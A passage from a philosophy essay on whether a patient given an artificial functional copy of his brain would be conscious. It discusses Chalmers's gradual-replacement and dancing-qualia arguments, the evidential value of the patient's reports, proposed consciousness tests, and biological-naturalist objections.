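In the standard case, surgeons replace the patient's whole brain at once, so he does not go through the series of intermediate systems. The argument still applies to him, because Chalmers needs intermediate systems such as Joe only to be possible, not to be built. If Robot is conscious, then a device with Robot's parts in Robot's states is conscious, whether surgeons installed it in an afternoon or over many years.

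This requires that a system's present makeup and state, not its history, determine whether it has experience. Someone could deny this by saying that a gradually replaced brain inherits consciousness from the living one, while a new device has none to inherit. Two devices with the same parts in the same states could then differ, one having a headache and the other feeling nothing. Neither side in the debate has much reason to accept this, since functionalists think both would be conscious, and biological naturalists who deny that silicon can produce experience think neither would be. A person's history may well matter to who he is, but that is separate from whether he is conscious.

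The series of gradual replacements has to start from the patient as he would have been with his own brain after the anaesthetic wore off, awake and asking for water. If the artificial brain has reached the corresponding state, it is the last member of that series, and by Chalmers's argument someone is conscious and feels thirsty.

Chalmers thinks the argument extends to functional isomorphs of any shape, size or material that can be reached through a series of isomorphs. The series could end in a network of homunculi like Cuda's, or in people of normal size who communicate with the body by radio. Some devices may be impossible to reach this way, for example because a chip cannot fit where a neuron was. Chalmers replies that gradual replacement must be possible for some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for organisation to determine experience in those systems but not in others. This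 reply still extends the argument only to other isomorphs.

Even for isomorphs, Chalmers offers the argument as a reason to find one view more plausible than its rivals, not as a proof. An opponent can still believe that Robot feels nothing if he accepts either that consciousness disappears suddenly or that a man like Joe is possible, and Chalmers aims to show that this is harder to accept than people expect. He compares Joe to Schrödinger's cat, which gave every interpretation of quantum mechanics something to explain without settling which was right. The objections from Block and Mogensen make the opponent's position easier to accept. A biological naturalist can resist the argument without contradicting any known fact if he accepts that Joe has a disorder of introspection, or that consciousness is vague and holistic. Without some such assumption, he has to explain how a thoughtful man who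 can describe every shade on the court could be wrong about nearly all he sees.

If the argument succeeds, the patient with an isomorphic brain wakes, and his experience is not much dimmer than before. The argument leaves open whether red looks the same to him. Chalmers points out that in a series of people whose experience changes gradually from red to blue, nobody need be badly mistaken, since each would see as many distinctions as he claimed to see, and as vividly. Someone could therefore wake with every colour changed, call the same things red as before, and not notice any difference. Chalmers tries to exclude this with a separate argument about switching between living and artificial circuits. He originally considered that argument stronger than the one about Joe, but according to Mogensen he now thinks the reverse.

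## Switching between living and artificial parts, and what the patient's report would prove

Chalmers calls his argument against such a change of colours "dancing qualia". It depends on a switch.

### Two circuits and a switch

Chalmers imagines that he sees red when he looks at an apple, while a silicon isomorph of him sees blue. Between them is a series of isomorphs with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, then 20 per cent, and so on. Ten changes that were each too small to notice could not turn red into blue. So at least two neighbours in the series must have experiences different enough that someone who had one straight after the other would notice, although the neighbours differ in only a tenth of their parts. Chalmers supposes that he is one of these two and calls the other Bill. Bill's experience may be only somewhat different from his, but for simplicity Chalmers supposes that Bill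 sees blue.

Surgeons now copy the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from Chalmers and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, next to the living tissue that does the same job. Both circuits always receive the same signals, so their states stay synchronized, but a switch lets only one at a time affect the rest of the brain. While the living circuit is in use, the backup has no effect and Chalmers still sees red. When someone flips the switch, he has the same working parts as Bill, plus some disconnected living tissue, so he should see blue. If someone flips it back and forth, red and blue will "dance" before his eyes.

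But he won't notice. The rest of his brain receives the same signals it would have received anyway, so he doesn't flinch, lose track of a conversation or say that the apple looks strange. He can't silently judge that it has changed colour either, since a new judgement would require a change in how his brain was working. If isomorphs could differ in experience, then, a sensible man could stare at an apple while his experience of it switched from red to blue and back, without ever noticing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the possibility of such isomorphs. He uses the same switch to argue against absent qualia, in which case the man's experience of the apple would alternate between vivid and faint.

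He relies on the principle that people can notice significant changes in their own experience. If the principle fails for chips, he argues, nobody can be sure that it holds for neurons. The molecules in a living brain are always changing, and natural selection favoured keeping the functions of neurons stable but not preserving properties that make no difference to function. In that case, everyone's experience of colour might be changing now without their noticing.

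Biological naturalists can answer that living cells keep doing the same chemistry even as individual molecules are replaced. If experience depends on that chemistry, the colours a person sees will stay the same in a living brain but may still change when a chip takes over. Biological naturalists then have to explain why this chemistry matters and the exact position of each atom doesn't. This is a gap in their theory, but the theory doesn't imply that everyone's colour experience keeps changing.

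### Why a tenth of the brain and not half

Chalmers concedes that if the switch controlled half the brain, one could reasonably say that flipping it created a new person. That would explain why nobody noticed a change, since the person seeing blue would never have seen red. He thinks the switch might control 20 or 25 per cent of the brain before this objection became a problem, and chooses 10 per cent to be safe.

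Switching only a small fraction of the brain at a time could hide a small difference in experience. Between a dark red and a slightly darker one there may be nine intermediate shades, each indistinguishable from the next. If an isomorph's red differed from the patient's by that much, a series of ten steps could pass from one to the other without a noticeable jump. Larger steps would reduce the difference that could go unnoticed, but they would bring back the doubt about who was looking at the apple. Chalmers's best answer is that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, the switch could control that whole area at once while leaving nearly all of the brain alone, and a single flip would reveal even the mildest noticeable difference. He adds that a difference too small to notice would hardly matter.

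He also admits that the argument doesn't cover experience at the edge of attention. Colours at the fringe of the visual field might change without anyone noticing, whatever the brain was made of. An opponent who relied on this exception would have to say that the colour of a patch depends on the brain's material while the patient ignores it and changes back when he looks at it, which few people would want to defend.

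An isomorph might also run much faster or slower than a brain, in which case surgeons couldn't connect one of its circuits to living tissue and expect both to work. They could still test a version that ran at the brain's speed, so an opponent could argue at most that a change of speed alone alters how colours look to the patient.

For the standard case, the most important gap in the switching test is that it can't show whether experience depends directly on a person's past. If it does, a man born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where his physical twin from the North sees red. The man who flips the switch keeps his own past, whereas the patient in the standard case receives a device that has none. Chalmers replies that history affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, and that it would be very strange for distant events to have an effect without any present trace. The device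 would have copies of the traces, so the patient seems fairly safe on this point.

### Whether anyone could compare the colours

Chalmers assumes that the man with the switch can compare red with blue. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) deny this. They accept that the experience changes when the switch flips, but distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. In their version, a man called Bob has a living visual cortex and a silicon duplicate of it. They call his body and brain CarboBob when the living cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one.

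To notice the difference, SiliBob would have to remember how the apple looked to CarboBob. But the brain has no store of past experiences to consult. It recalls a colour, they argue, by reusing some of the machinery that produces the experience of seeing it, and SiliBob's machinery is silicon. So he remembers the apple as blue, sees it as blue and has no change to report.

They make the point more vivid with a switch that instantly replaces Bob's entire brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the original. SiliBob's brain would be the same if there had never been a CarboBob, so nothing in SiliBob's experience can depend on how things looked to CarboBob. This is very close to the standard case. A patient who woke with altered colours would also remember his front door, his wedding and the apples of his childhood in the altered colours. He might think hard about whether red looked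 right and sincerely conclude that it looked as it always had.

This explains well how someone could miss a change over time, but it works less well for two colours that he sees at the same moment. In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, Hawthorne imagines two physically identical men, Fred and Twin Fred. Someone tells each of them that the right side of his visual field will change several times over the next five minutes, without his knowing when. This is a lie in Fred's case, and he sees continuous red, but it is true for Twin Fred, whose right visual field switches between red and blue. After four minutes each man compares left with right and judges, with some hesitation, that they match. Fred is correct, but Twin Fred is seeing red on one side and blue on the other.

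Hawthorne uses the case to make a point about how people refer to their own experiences, and he doubts whether a man like Twin Fred is possible. But surgeons could arrange something similar with Chalmers's switch. The visual cortex on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the surgeons could install the silicon circuit on one side only. If silicon produced blue, a man facing a red wall would see a boundary between red and blue but say the wall was plain red. He wouldn't need to remember anything, and a single system would see both colours at once. Van Heuveln and colleagues' account of memory doesn't explain this mistake, so Chalmers's argument still has some force.

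Aides suggests that the man with the switch might notice something after all. If brains are partly random, two circuits with the same input will drift into slightly different states, and switching between them may produce a sequence that neither would have produced alone. He compares this to a program that generates a slightly different video each time it runs. Any two of these videos would look normal, but a third made by alternating their frames might flicker. The man might say that the apple looked wrong. But he might say the same if both circuits were alive, because the mismatch in their states would cause the problem. Surgeons could prevent it by updating the idle circuit to match the active one just before each switch, as van Heuveln and colleagues assume they would.

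### Why Chalmers changed his ranking

In research on change blindness, people have failed to notice a large change in a picture even when it kept repeating and they knew that one would occur. According to *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, these findings led Chalmers to concede in 2010 that the dancing qualia argument gives "something less than a reductio". In later remarks that the paper quotes, he said he now prefers the argument from gradual replacement, because the error in a dancing case, however large, lasts only a moment and is partly explained by the massive switching in the brain at that moment, whereas a half-replaced man whose experience had faded would be hugely wrong about it for as long as he lived.

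*What Panpsychists Should Reject* responds that change blindness is a poor comparison. An observer can see the change in a picture once he attends to the right spot, whereas the man with the switch could stare at the apple all day without seeing it change colour. The paper also suggests leaving the switch in its second position. In its example, a woman, Marta, has a terrible headache that stops when the switch connects a different circuit. If nobody switches it back, she'll go on believing that she has a terrible headache, so her error is no longer momentary.

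This modification works for pain that disappears, but not for colours that change. If the switch stays in its second position, a man who sees blue and calls it "red" makes no ongoing mistake about how many shades he sees or how vivid they are. His only error was to miss the change when it happened, the kind of error Chalmers now finds easier to accept. So the argument that an isomorphic patient would wake with some vivid experience is stronger than the argument that his red would be the same as before.

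### What "I feel the same" is worth

Chalmers points out that, in principle, surgeons could install the switch and ask him what happened. He says there would be no point, because everyone already knows that he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that organisation determines experience. He admits that this wouldn't be a proof, but "the evidence will be hard to seriously dispute."

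These remarks are hard to reconcile. If everyone knows what the patient will say, and he will say it whether or not his experience changes, hearing it shouldn't affect anyone's opinion.

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let E be the hypothesis that the patient in the standard case is conscious, and R his report that he feels the same as before. An observer who hears the report should believe E to this degree:

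P(E given R) = P(R given E) × P(E) ÷ [P(R given E) × P(E) + P(R given not-E) × P(not-E)]

What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is P(R given E) divided by P(R given not-E). It measures how much more likely the report is if the patient is conscious than if he isn't. Suppose that the device is an isomorph and that the patient's own brain would have produced the report. The device will then produce it too, whether or not anyone is conscious. Both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. A doctor who thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance of consciousness gets

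1 × 0.3 ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3

and still thinks 30 per cent. A colleague who began at 95 per cent stays at 95. A thousand more patients with isomorphic brains wouldn't help, since multiplying by 1 a thousand times changes nothing. It makes no difference either if the patient weeps with relief or writes a book about his recovery, because the device would produce the tears and the book on either hypothesis.

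In practice the doctors wouldn't be certain that the device was an isomorph, so they could learn something from the report. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineers made a good copy. A good copy is certain to produce the report, while a bad one has a 10 per cent chance of doing so and, for simplicity, is never conscious. After the report, the chance that the copy is good rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. A functionalist who is 95 per cent sure that a good copy would be conscious goes from 47.5 per cent to about 86 per cent confidence that this patient is. A sceptic who thinks a good copy has only a 5 per cent chance of being conscious goes from 2.5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. Both now have more reason to think the engineers made a good copy, but they still disagree about whether a good copy would be conscious.

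Despite the calculation, the patient's ordinary remarks can still show which experience he has, if he has any, though they can't show that he has any. If he says that his head hurts, his nurse learns that the device is in the state that corresponds to a headache rather than hunger. Anyone who already believes that the device supports experience should then give him a painkiller.

One form of biological naturalism holds that even an exact functional copy of a brain would lack experience. Researchers usually study the contents of consciousness by presenting something and asking people what they perceive, and the copy would give the same answers as the original. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out that, on this view, a patient with an implant might report seeing something without experiencing it. The paper treats this as a serious problem for the view,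 because no measurement could ever detect consciousness and disputes about it might never end.

This is a real problem for the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Functionalists partly share the problem, because they can't cite the patient's words as proof that they were right. If Chalmers's conclusion about isomorphs is hard to dispute, the reason is his argument that rational people don't make such large mistakes about their experience, and the operation wouldn't strengthen that argument.

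### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test in 2019 that relies on introspection, meaning attention to one's own experience. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, doctors temporarily suppress one small region of a person's brain and connect a silicon chip that takes over that region's work. The person then checks whether any part of his experience has gone missing. The doctors go on to the next region if he says that nothing has, and stop if he notices a loss. He passes if they replace his whole brain with silicon and he never notices a loss.

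Schneider thinks a test is necessary for two reasons. First, carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter for life, so they may also differ in ways that matter for consciousness. Second, people do a great deal without conscious thought, such as driving a familiar car or working out an object's shape from the light that reaches the eye, and a silicon brain might do everything without conscious thought.

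She requires the regions to be smaller than anything that a theory under consideration treats as the basis of consciousness, so that experience would be lost gradually. A single failure could come from a badly wired chip, so only a long run of failures would count against silicon itself. She also excludes chips deliberately designed to send false signals, which she thinks would be hard to build.

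Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has what they call an audience problem. The only people who need it are those who think a silicon-brained patient might say he is conscious and be wrong. But then they have no good reason to believe him when 90 per cent of his brain is silicon, or 60 per cent. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't help, Udell and Schwitzgebel add, because people sometimes slip into an error more easily by degrees.

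The objection doesn't depend on any particular theory of introspection. Some philosophers think real introspection can't be wrong, because the judgement "I'm experiencing this" contains the experience itself. A sceptic who agrees will say that a silicon brain without experience doesn't introspect and only produces similar words, and will wonder at what stage of the replacement the patient stopped introspecting. Others think introspection is a fallible process by which one part of the mind gathers information about another. A sceptic who holds this view will wonder when the patient's introspection began to give wrong answers.

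Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with another brain in which introspection relies on signals from elsewhere. If a chip replaces the region that normally produces thirst, and the chip sends out the usual signals, the person will conclude after careful attention that he is as thirsty as ever. The engineers designed the chip only to reproduce the region's signals, not to deceive him.

Udell and Schwitzgebel may be too pessimistic about how many people the test could persuade. Schneider doesn't expect chips to match neurons at the finest scale, so the patient's report isn't fixed in advance as it would be for an isomorph. Someone who agrees with Godfrey-Smith or Cao that fine details of living tissue matter may well think that they affect what a person notices and says, as well as what he feels. That person would be surprised if a patient got through the whole test without complaint, and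 the likelihood ratio would be greater than 1. Udell and Schwitzgebel themselves allow that a theorist who cares about feedback between regions, such as a supporter of integrated information theory, might use the gradual procedure to check that the finished device has the right internal structure as well as the right behaviour. So the test could persuade people who doubt that the brain's organisation has survived, but not those who doubt that organisation is enough for consciousness.

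A second test, which Schneider developed with Edwin Turner, would not work on the patient. They designed it for an AI system that its developers have cut off from the internet and taught very little about minds. The examiners ask the system about ideas such as surviving its own deletion or swapping bodies, and look for understanding that it could have gained only from conscious experience. The patient's device would contain what he had read and heard about consciousness, so it could talk about swapping bodies just because he had once seen a film about it.

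### Half a visual field

To get a more reliable report, Masataka Watanabe of the University of Tokyo proposed building an artificial hemisphere that contains a candidate mechanism for visual consciousness and testing whether anyone sees anything in its half of the visual field (*Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, 2014). In later descriptions from the university, surgeons would replace one of the subject's own hemispheres with the machine and connect it to the living one. If the subject saw the machine's half of the visual field as well as his own, the researchers would conclude that consciousness had arisen in the machine.

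The idea came from the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's observation that patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated seemed to have two independent streams of consciousness. If each hemisphere can support a stream by itself, and the two normally combine in a single view, perhaps a living hemisphere could combine with an artificial one. The connection would run through the three fibre bundles that join the hemispheres, according to Research Features' *Rethinking consciousness*. The largest is the corpus callosum.

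Watanabe thinks that no observer can establish whether a machine is conscious by watching its behaviour or examining its mechanism, so this test is necessary. In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) calls for "seeing for ourselves". A notice for one of his talks, OIST's *Career Exploration*, compares research without such a test to building flying machines by trial and error in space, where the builders could not try them out.

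The test has one clear advantage over Schneider's because half of the subject's brain stays alive throughout, so even a committed sceptic can agree that a conscious person is taking it. But the living half receives information from the machine only through the fibres. If a red ball appears on the machine's side, signals about it reach the living hemisphere, and the subject can say "a red ball" whether or not the machine consciously sees anything.

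Watanabe contrasts his design with existing neural devices and relies on copying the natural connections between the hemispheres to ensure that the experience is authentic. Presumably he thinks these connections carry too little information for a living hemisphere to construct a detailed picture of the other side by itself, so if the subject sees one, the machine must be producing it. Copying the connections would then be a sensible precaution against a device that simply feeds images into living tissue.

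The test doesn't deal with a machine that works exactly like the missing hemisphere. Such a machine would send the usual signals across the fibres, and the living half would respond as it always had, so the subject would say that he saw the whole room. If the machine had no experience, he would see half a room and judge that he saw all of it, which is Twin Fred's mistake on a larger scale. His report would convince only people who already accept Chalmers's main premise, that an attentive person can't be so wrong. Udell and Schwitzgebel's audience problem therefore applies to this test as well.

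A negative result would be easier to interpret. If the subject complained that everything on one side was missing, either the connection or the machine would be at fault, and Watanabe could try a different mechanism. The tests would then show which mechanisms let a person report a complete view, which would be useful even to someone who doubted that the machine saw anything. In the longer plan that Research Features describes, the person's memories gradually move into the device, then the living hemispheres shut down and the person carries on in two mechanical ones. After that, as in the standard case, no living hemisphere would remain to report on the artificial ones.

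### What the patient could know about himself

The patient might seem to have evidence that nobody else has. If he wakes with a headache, he doesn't have to infer that something hurts. On the view that a judgement about a pain contains the pain, he knows that he is conscious and that an artificial brain can produce pain. But he can't prove it to the doctor, who would hear the same words from a device that felt nothing. Both could be completely rational, even if the doctor remained only 30 per cent confident and the patient was certain.

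Philosophers who think of introspection as a process that gathers information will trust the patient's report less. The process in the patient's device would run the same way and give the same result whether or not there was a pain to detect. A conscious patient would be right to say he was conscious, but on this view the same process would have led him to say so even if he weren't.

This dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. Hawthorne considers an idea from Chalmers's work, that a person's evidence includes the character of his experience. Twin Fred would then have different evidence from Fred, and would be wildly irrational to judge that a red side and a blue side matched. Hawthorne finds this implausible, because Twin Fred has attended as carefully as anyone could. Twin Fred seems instead to have no access to the fact that would correct him. But a headache is a more favourable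 case than Twin Fred's comparison, because the patient only has to recognise that something hurts, not judge whether two experiences are alike.

He is in a much weaker position to know whether his experience is the same as before. He has to rely on memory, and the device supplies both the memory and the experience that he compares with it. Hawthorne notes that ordinary people may know that two of their experiences match even if someone like Twin Fred is possible, because they have no reason to think that they are in his situation. Fred does have a reason, since someone has told him that his colours will change. The patient has one too, because he knows that he has a new brain. If he has read any philosophy on the subject, he'll also know that his red might have changed without leaving him any way to tell. He could reasonably report that he is awake and that his head hurts, while admitting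 that he can't be sure it hurts the way it used to.

### A device that could give the wrong answer

With an imperfect device, a patient might not say what he would have said with his living brain, and this makes his report more useful as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient's colour experience has faded. He expects a patient with faded colours to complain 40 per cent of the time. He expects a patient with normal colours to complain 10 per cent of the time, because people often complain after surgery. The observer's estimate then rises to about 63 per cent if the patient complains, and falls to about 22 per cent if the patient says that everything looks fine.

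The result depends on why the observer chose 40 and 10. He must think whatever dulls the colours also affects the device's processing in a way that can change what the patient judges and says. Someone who thinks experience depends only on the material, with no effect on processing, would give the same figure for both kinds of patient, so neither a complaint nor its absence would change his view.

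Experiments could help everybody else separate some of the explanations. Surgeons could use Chalmers's switch with a silicon circuit that was only approximately right, and flip it without telling the patient when. They could also switch between two living circuits, or two silicon ones, to measure how often switching itself causes complaints. If patients complained only when the silicon was in use, engineers could restore one missing feature at a time, such as the slow chemical signals that spread between cells, and see which one brought the colours back. That would be good evidence about what a brain needs to judge and report its experience normally.

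It could also create a problem for either side. If coarse chips that left out most of the chemistry never produced a complaint, people who think those details affect both experience and judgement would have to explain why. Functionalists would have a similar problem if every silicon design produced the same complaint, even after years of improvement. They would probably answer that some unknown part of the organisation had not been copied, and they might be right. But if engineers found that part and added it, the complaints would stop, and the patient's report would again be the same under every hypothesis.

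The patient's lack of complaints is less reassuring if the fault is in the parts that would notice it. A careless copy of the brain could leave him with something like Anton syndrome, blind but sure that he could see. His doctors could at least discover this by testing his sight. In the standard case they would need many such checks, because the same device would produce both his report and any doubts he had about it.

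## Reasons to think that nobody would wake

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think the patient might never wake even if the engineers copied the brain without mistakes. Block and Mogensen have shown how this view can be held despite the argument from gradual replacement, but that isn't a reason to believe it. Its supporters need to explain what a living brain has that the device lacks, and they disagree widely on the answer.

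### Searle's room and the patient's head

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. He becomes so good at this that Chinese speakers outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that the program can't be enough for understanding. Ten years later, Searle set out the argument in steps:

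1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.
5. Brains cause minds.
6. So anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and it can't get them just by running a program.

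The argument applies more directly to the emulation than to the other devices that surgeons might install. In principle, a man could do the emulation's work by hand. He would receive signals from the optic nerve as symbols, look up the rule for each simulated neuron, and send out symbols that moved the patient's lips. Searle describes a similar arrangement in his reply to people who proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motors. The man inside doesn't know that he is moving the robot's arm. Likewise, a man doing the emulation's work wouldn't know that the patient's body was short of water, and he wouldn't feel thirsty because of it.

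People who expect the emulation to wake don't think he would. As with Chalmers's demon, they expect any experience to belong to the whole system of rules and records. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and records and work entirely in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing. But something can be true of what is inside a person without being true of the person. For example, a pregnant woman can be awake while the baby inside her is asleep. Searle's more serious answer is that a system that only produces symbols in response to other symbols has nothing remotely like an English speaker's understanding, but that is the claim in dispute.

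His conclusion about causal powers is harder to reject, mainly because it commits him to so little. He compares it to saying that an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. But nobody knows how to measure a power to cause minds the way engineers measure an engine's output, so his conclusion amounts to saying that an artificial brain must do whatever makes brains conscious. A functionalist can agree and add that having the right organisation is what makes a brain conscious.

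Searle considers it "up for grabs" whether only living tissue qualifies. In 1980 he compared the question to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. For the standard case, he predicts only that the right program would not be enough to wake the patient. The hardware might conceivably do so anyway, just as a computer gives off heat and a humming noise, but he dismisses this as scientifically out of the question without giving an argument. Despite his doubts about silicon, he leaves open whether a device made of artificial neurons would work.

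### Simulated storms and working prostheses

In 1980 Searle compared a simulated mind with a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody drenched, and a simulated fire, which burns nothing down. In 1990 he added that nobody could digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion.

Unlike a weather forecast, a prosthesis acts on a body. The artificial pancreas that some people with diabetes wear contains a program that calculates how much insulin they need and a pump that delivers it. The program contains only numbers that stand for blood sugar, but the wearer's blood sugar really falls. The device does the pancreas's work of regulating blood sugar, but it can't make insulin, so someone has to fill the pump.

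An artificial brain would likewise really control the patient's breathing and move his hand. To know whether it would also produce experience, we would have to know whether experience is more like regulation or insulin. Searle thinks it is more like insulin. He calls mental states a product of the brain and compares them with milk and sugar, the products of lactation and photosynthesis. He is right that moving a hand doesn't show that anyone feels anything, but the storm comparison only illustrates his view of experience and gives no independent support for it.

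Simulating a process does sometimes reproduce it. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds. Ned Block made the comparison more carefully in a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He granted that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine could carry out the computations that describe water turning to ice without freezing anything. Block thinks we don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

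The comparison hardly applies to a whole artificial brain with a physical part for each neuron, because real currents pass between the parts instead of being calculated. Such a device is more like Barney Clark's artificial heart, which pumped blood rather than simulating pumping. Anyone who thinks that nobody would wake with it has to name something that living neurons do and its parts don't.

### Whether the device would have to be alive

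The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. Unlike a chip, a neuron constantly maintains itself and renews the conditions for its own existence.

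Much of his evidence concerns how hard it is to separate a brain's signalling from its upkeep. Besides the nitric oxide that Cao discusses, he cites a study in which some of a neuron's spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Other neurons receive those spikes along with the rest. To make a chip fire at the same moments, engineers would have to give it a variable that rose and fell as the level of those compounds would have, even though the chip wouldn't need the protection.

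Seth also uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Ordinary software can outlast any machine that runs it, but only because computers constantly use energy to correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, so they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

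Silicon can be like this too. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure a type of chip, and some of the results relied on the spatial layout of the components. Others depended on room temperature, a problem he tried to overcome by evolving his chips in fridges set to different temperatures. A program written for one such chip might fail on another of the same model.

These findings are evidence about how hard a brain would be to copy, but it is still a hypothesis that experience depends on the upkeep itself and not just on the signals it affects. Seth accepts that his arguments don't rule out consciousness in silicon. He also describes measurements that could settle part of the question. A large-scale description of a system is causally closed if intervening on the fine details gives no more control over large-scale behavior than intervening at the large scale does.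 Engineers design computers to be closed in this way, so that a programmer can ignore individual transistors. Neuroscientists could measure how far the same is true of brains. The result would indicate how detailed a copy had to be, but not whether such a copy would be conscious.

Other critics ask what is special about life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If he is right, engineers could in principle give those properties to a nonliving device. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that a simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary for consciousness.

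The standard case is more complicated than that of a computer in a data centre because the patient's body is still alive. He digests food, heals and runs a fever, and when his device registers hunger, his blood is actually low in sugar. If consciousness requires only that a system regulate a living body, the patient qualifies, and his device is a replacement organ like Clark's artificial heart. If the cells that do the regulating have to be alive themselves, he doesn't qualify. Seth's definition is compatible with both answers. Since he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like, he should presumably give this patient better odds than a program with no body.

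### Roles and what fills them

SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises a paper in which Block argues that many theories of consciousness neglect a compelling alternative to functionalism, in which consciousness also needs the biological mechanisms that underlie the brain's computations. His proposal is about how a brain does its work, not whether it is alive. He distinguishes a role, the abstract pattern of what causes what, from its realizer, the thing that fills the role. In the three-unit network described earlier, the role is the table of eight rows, and the realizer is a set of living cells in one version and a set of relays in the other.

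Block told Carroll that, unlike Seth, he doesn't think the material itself matters. Neurons work by moving ions such as potassium and calcium. He suggests that something with similar mechanisms but different ions might work too, and he doesn't even rule out silicon.

A functionalist will answer that the realizer has an organisation too. Ions cross a membrane according to rules, and engineers could add those rules to the specification. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Block expects this answer and replies that anyone who keeps moving to lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational. That may be true, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on anything at that level. To show that, he needs to identify a particular mechanism there and give a reason to think that it matters for consciousness.

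Block's candidate, which he calls speculation, is that brains alternate between electrical signals within cells and mostly chemical signals between them. He sees comb jellies, sea animals with an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, as an evolutionary dead end, and says that animals with electrochemical systems became much more complex. Comb jellies are still alive, however, and Block says that the evidence about their place in the history of animals is changing.

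A bigger problem with the example is that natural selection favours a mechanism for what it enables an animal to do. If electrochemical signalling succeeded because it made complex behaviour possible, an electronic device that supported the same behaviour equally well would have the same advantage. The history of comb jellies would then explain why our brains use chemicals without giving a reason to think that experience needs them.

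Block told Carroll that we have to judge whether unfamiliar beings are conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, either from what our brains compute or from the mechanisms that do the computing. He sees no reason to favour one over the other and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who shared these odds would think a patient with a perfect electronic copy of their brain was about as likely as not to be conscious. Block is sure, however, that a machine that just looks up a stored reply to every possible remark would not be conscious.

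### Why the wiring of the hardware could matter

According to integrated information theory, the mechanism also matters, but not for biological reasons. To calculate Φ, one lists the physical units of a system and works out how likely each of their possible states is to lead to each next state. One then divides the system into pieces and measures how much of this structure the division destroys. The units must be physical, such as neurons or transistors, so a simulated neuron doesn't count just because a program refers to it.

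In the network of three relays, each relay's next state depends on the other two, so any cut that divides the network would break at least one of these dependencies. An ordinary computer could emulate the relays by storing a number for each. While the processor is fetching the number for A, a change to the number for C affects only C's own place in memory, so C's memory could be cut off from the rest of the machine at that moment without affecting the rest. The theory therefore treats an emulation as many small systems, whereas a device with a physical link for every synapse would count as one system, as a brain does.

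A follower of Chalmers will reply that C's number does affect A's by the end of the program's cycle. The patient's reports are also a problem for integrated information theory. If surgeons moved him from a neuron-like device to an emulation and he described the same headache, the theory's supporters would have to say that he had stopped feeling it. Chalmers's argument about Joe therefore applies to them as much as to biological naturalists.

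In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) point out another odd consequence of the theory. A brain could have a high Φ while all its neurons were silent, because Φ depends on what the parts could do to one another, not on what they are doing. If surgeons connected a neuron-like device and turned on its power, the patient might already be conscious before the surgeons started any activity in it.

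### Fields, souls and living bodies

Some theorists associate consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. On their view, an artificial brain would have to reproduce the field as well as the signals. Chips would probably produce a very different field, and moving the machine to the next room would change it again, so the patient would not wake with his usual experience unless engineers recreated the missing field. One objection is that people stay conscious in an MRI scanner, whose magnetic field is far stronger than the brain's. A field theorist can answer that the scanner's main field is steady and that only the brain's own changing pattern matters. But that pattern largely follows the activity of the neurons, so it is hard to show that the field adds anything to experience beyond what the neurons contribute.

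Substance dualists think the mind is a separate, non-physical thing that interacts with the brain. If it interacts by altering what neurons do, a device that follows only the physical rules will lack the mind's influence. The patient should then behave strangely or not at all, which the surgeons could see. If the mind can act through the device as it acted through the brain, the patient would wake. Dualism alone doesn't settle which would happen. Block also complained to Carroll that dualism introduces a mystery without explaining consciousness. Chalmers, a dualist of another kind, still expects a patient with an isomorphic brain to wake.

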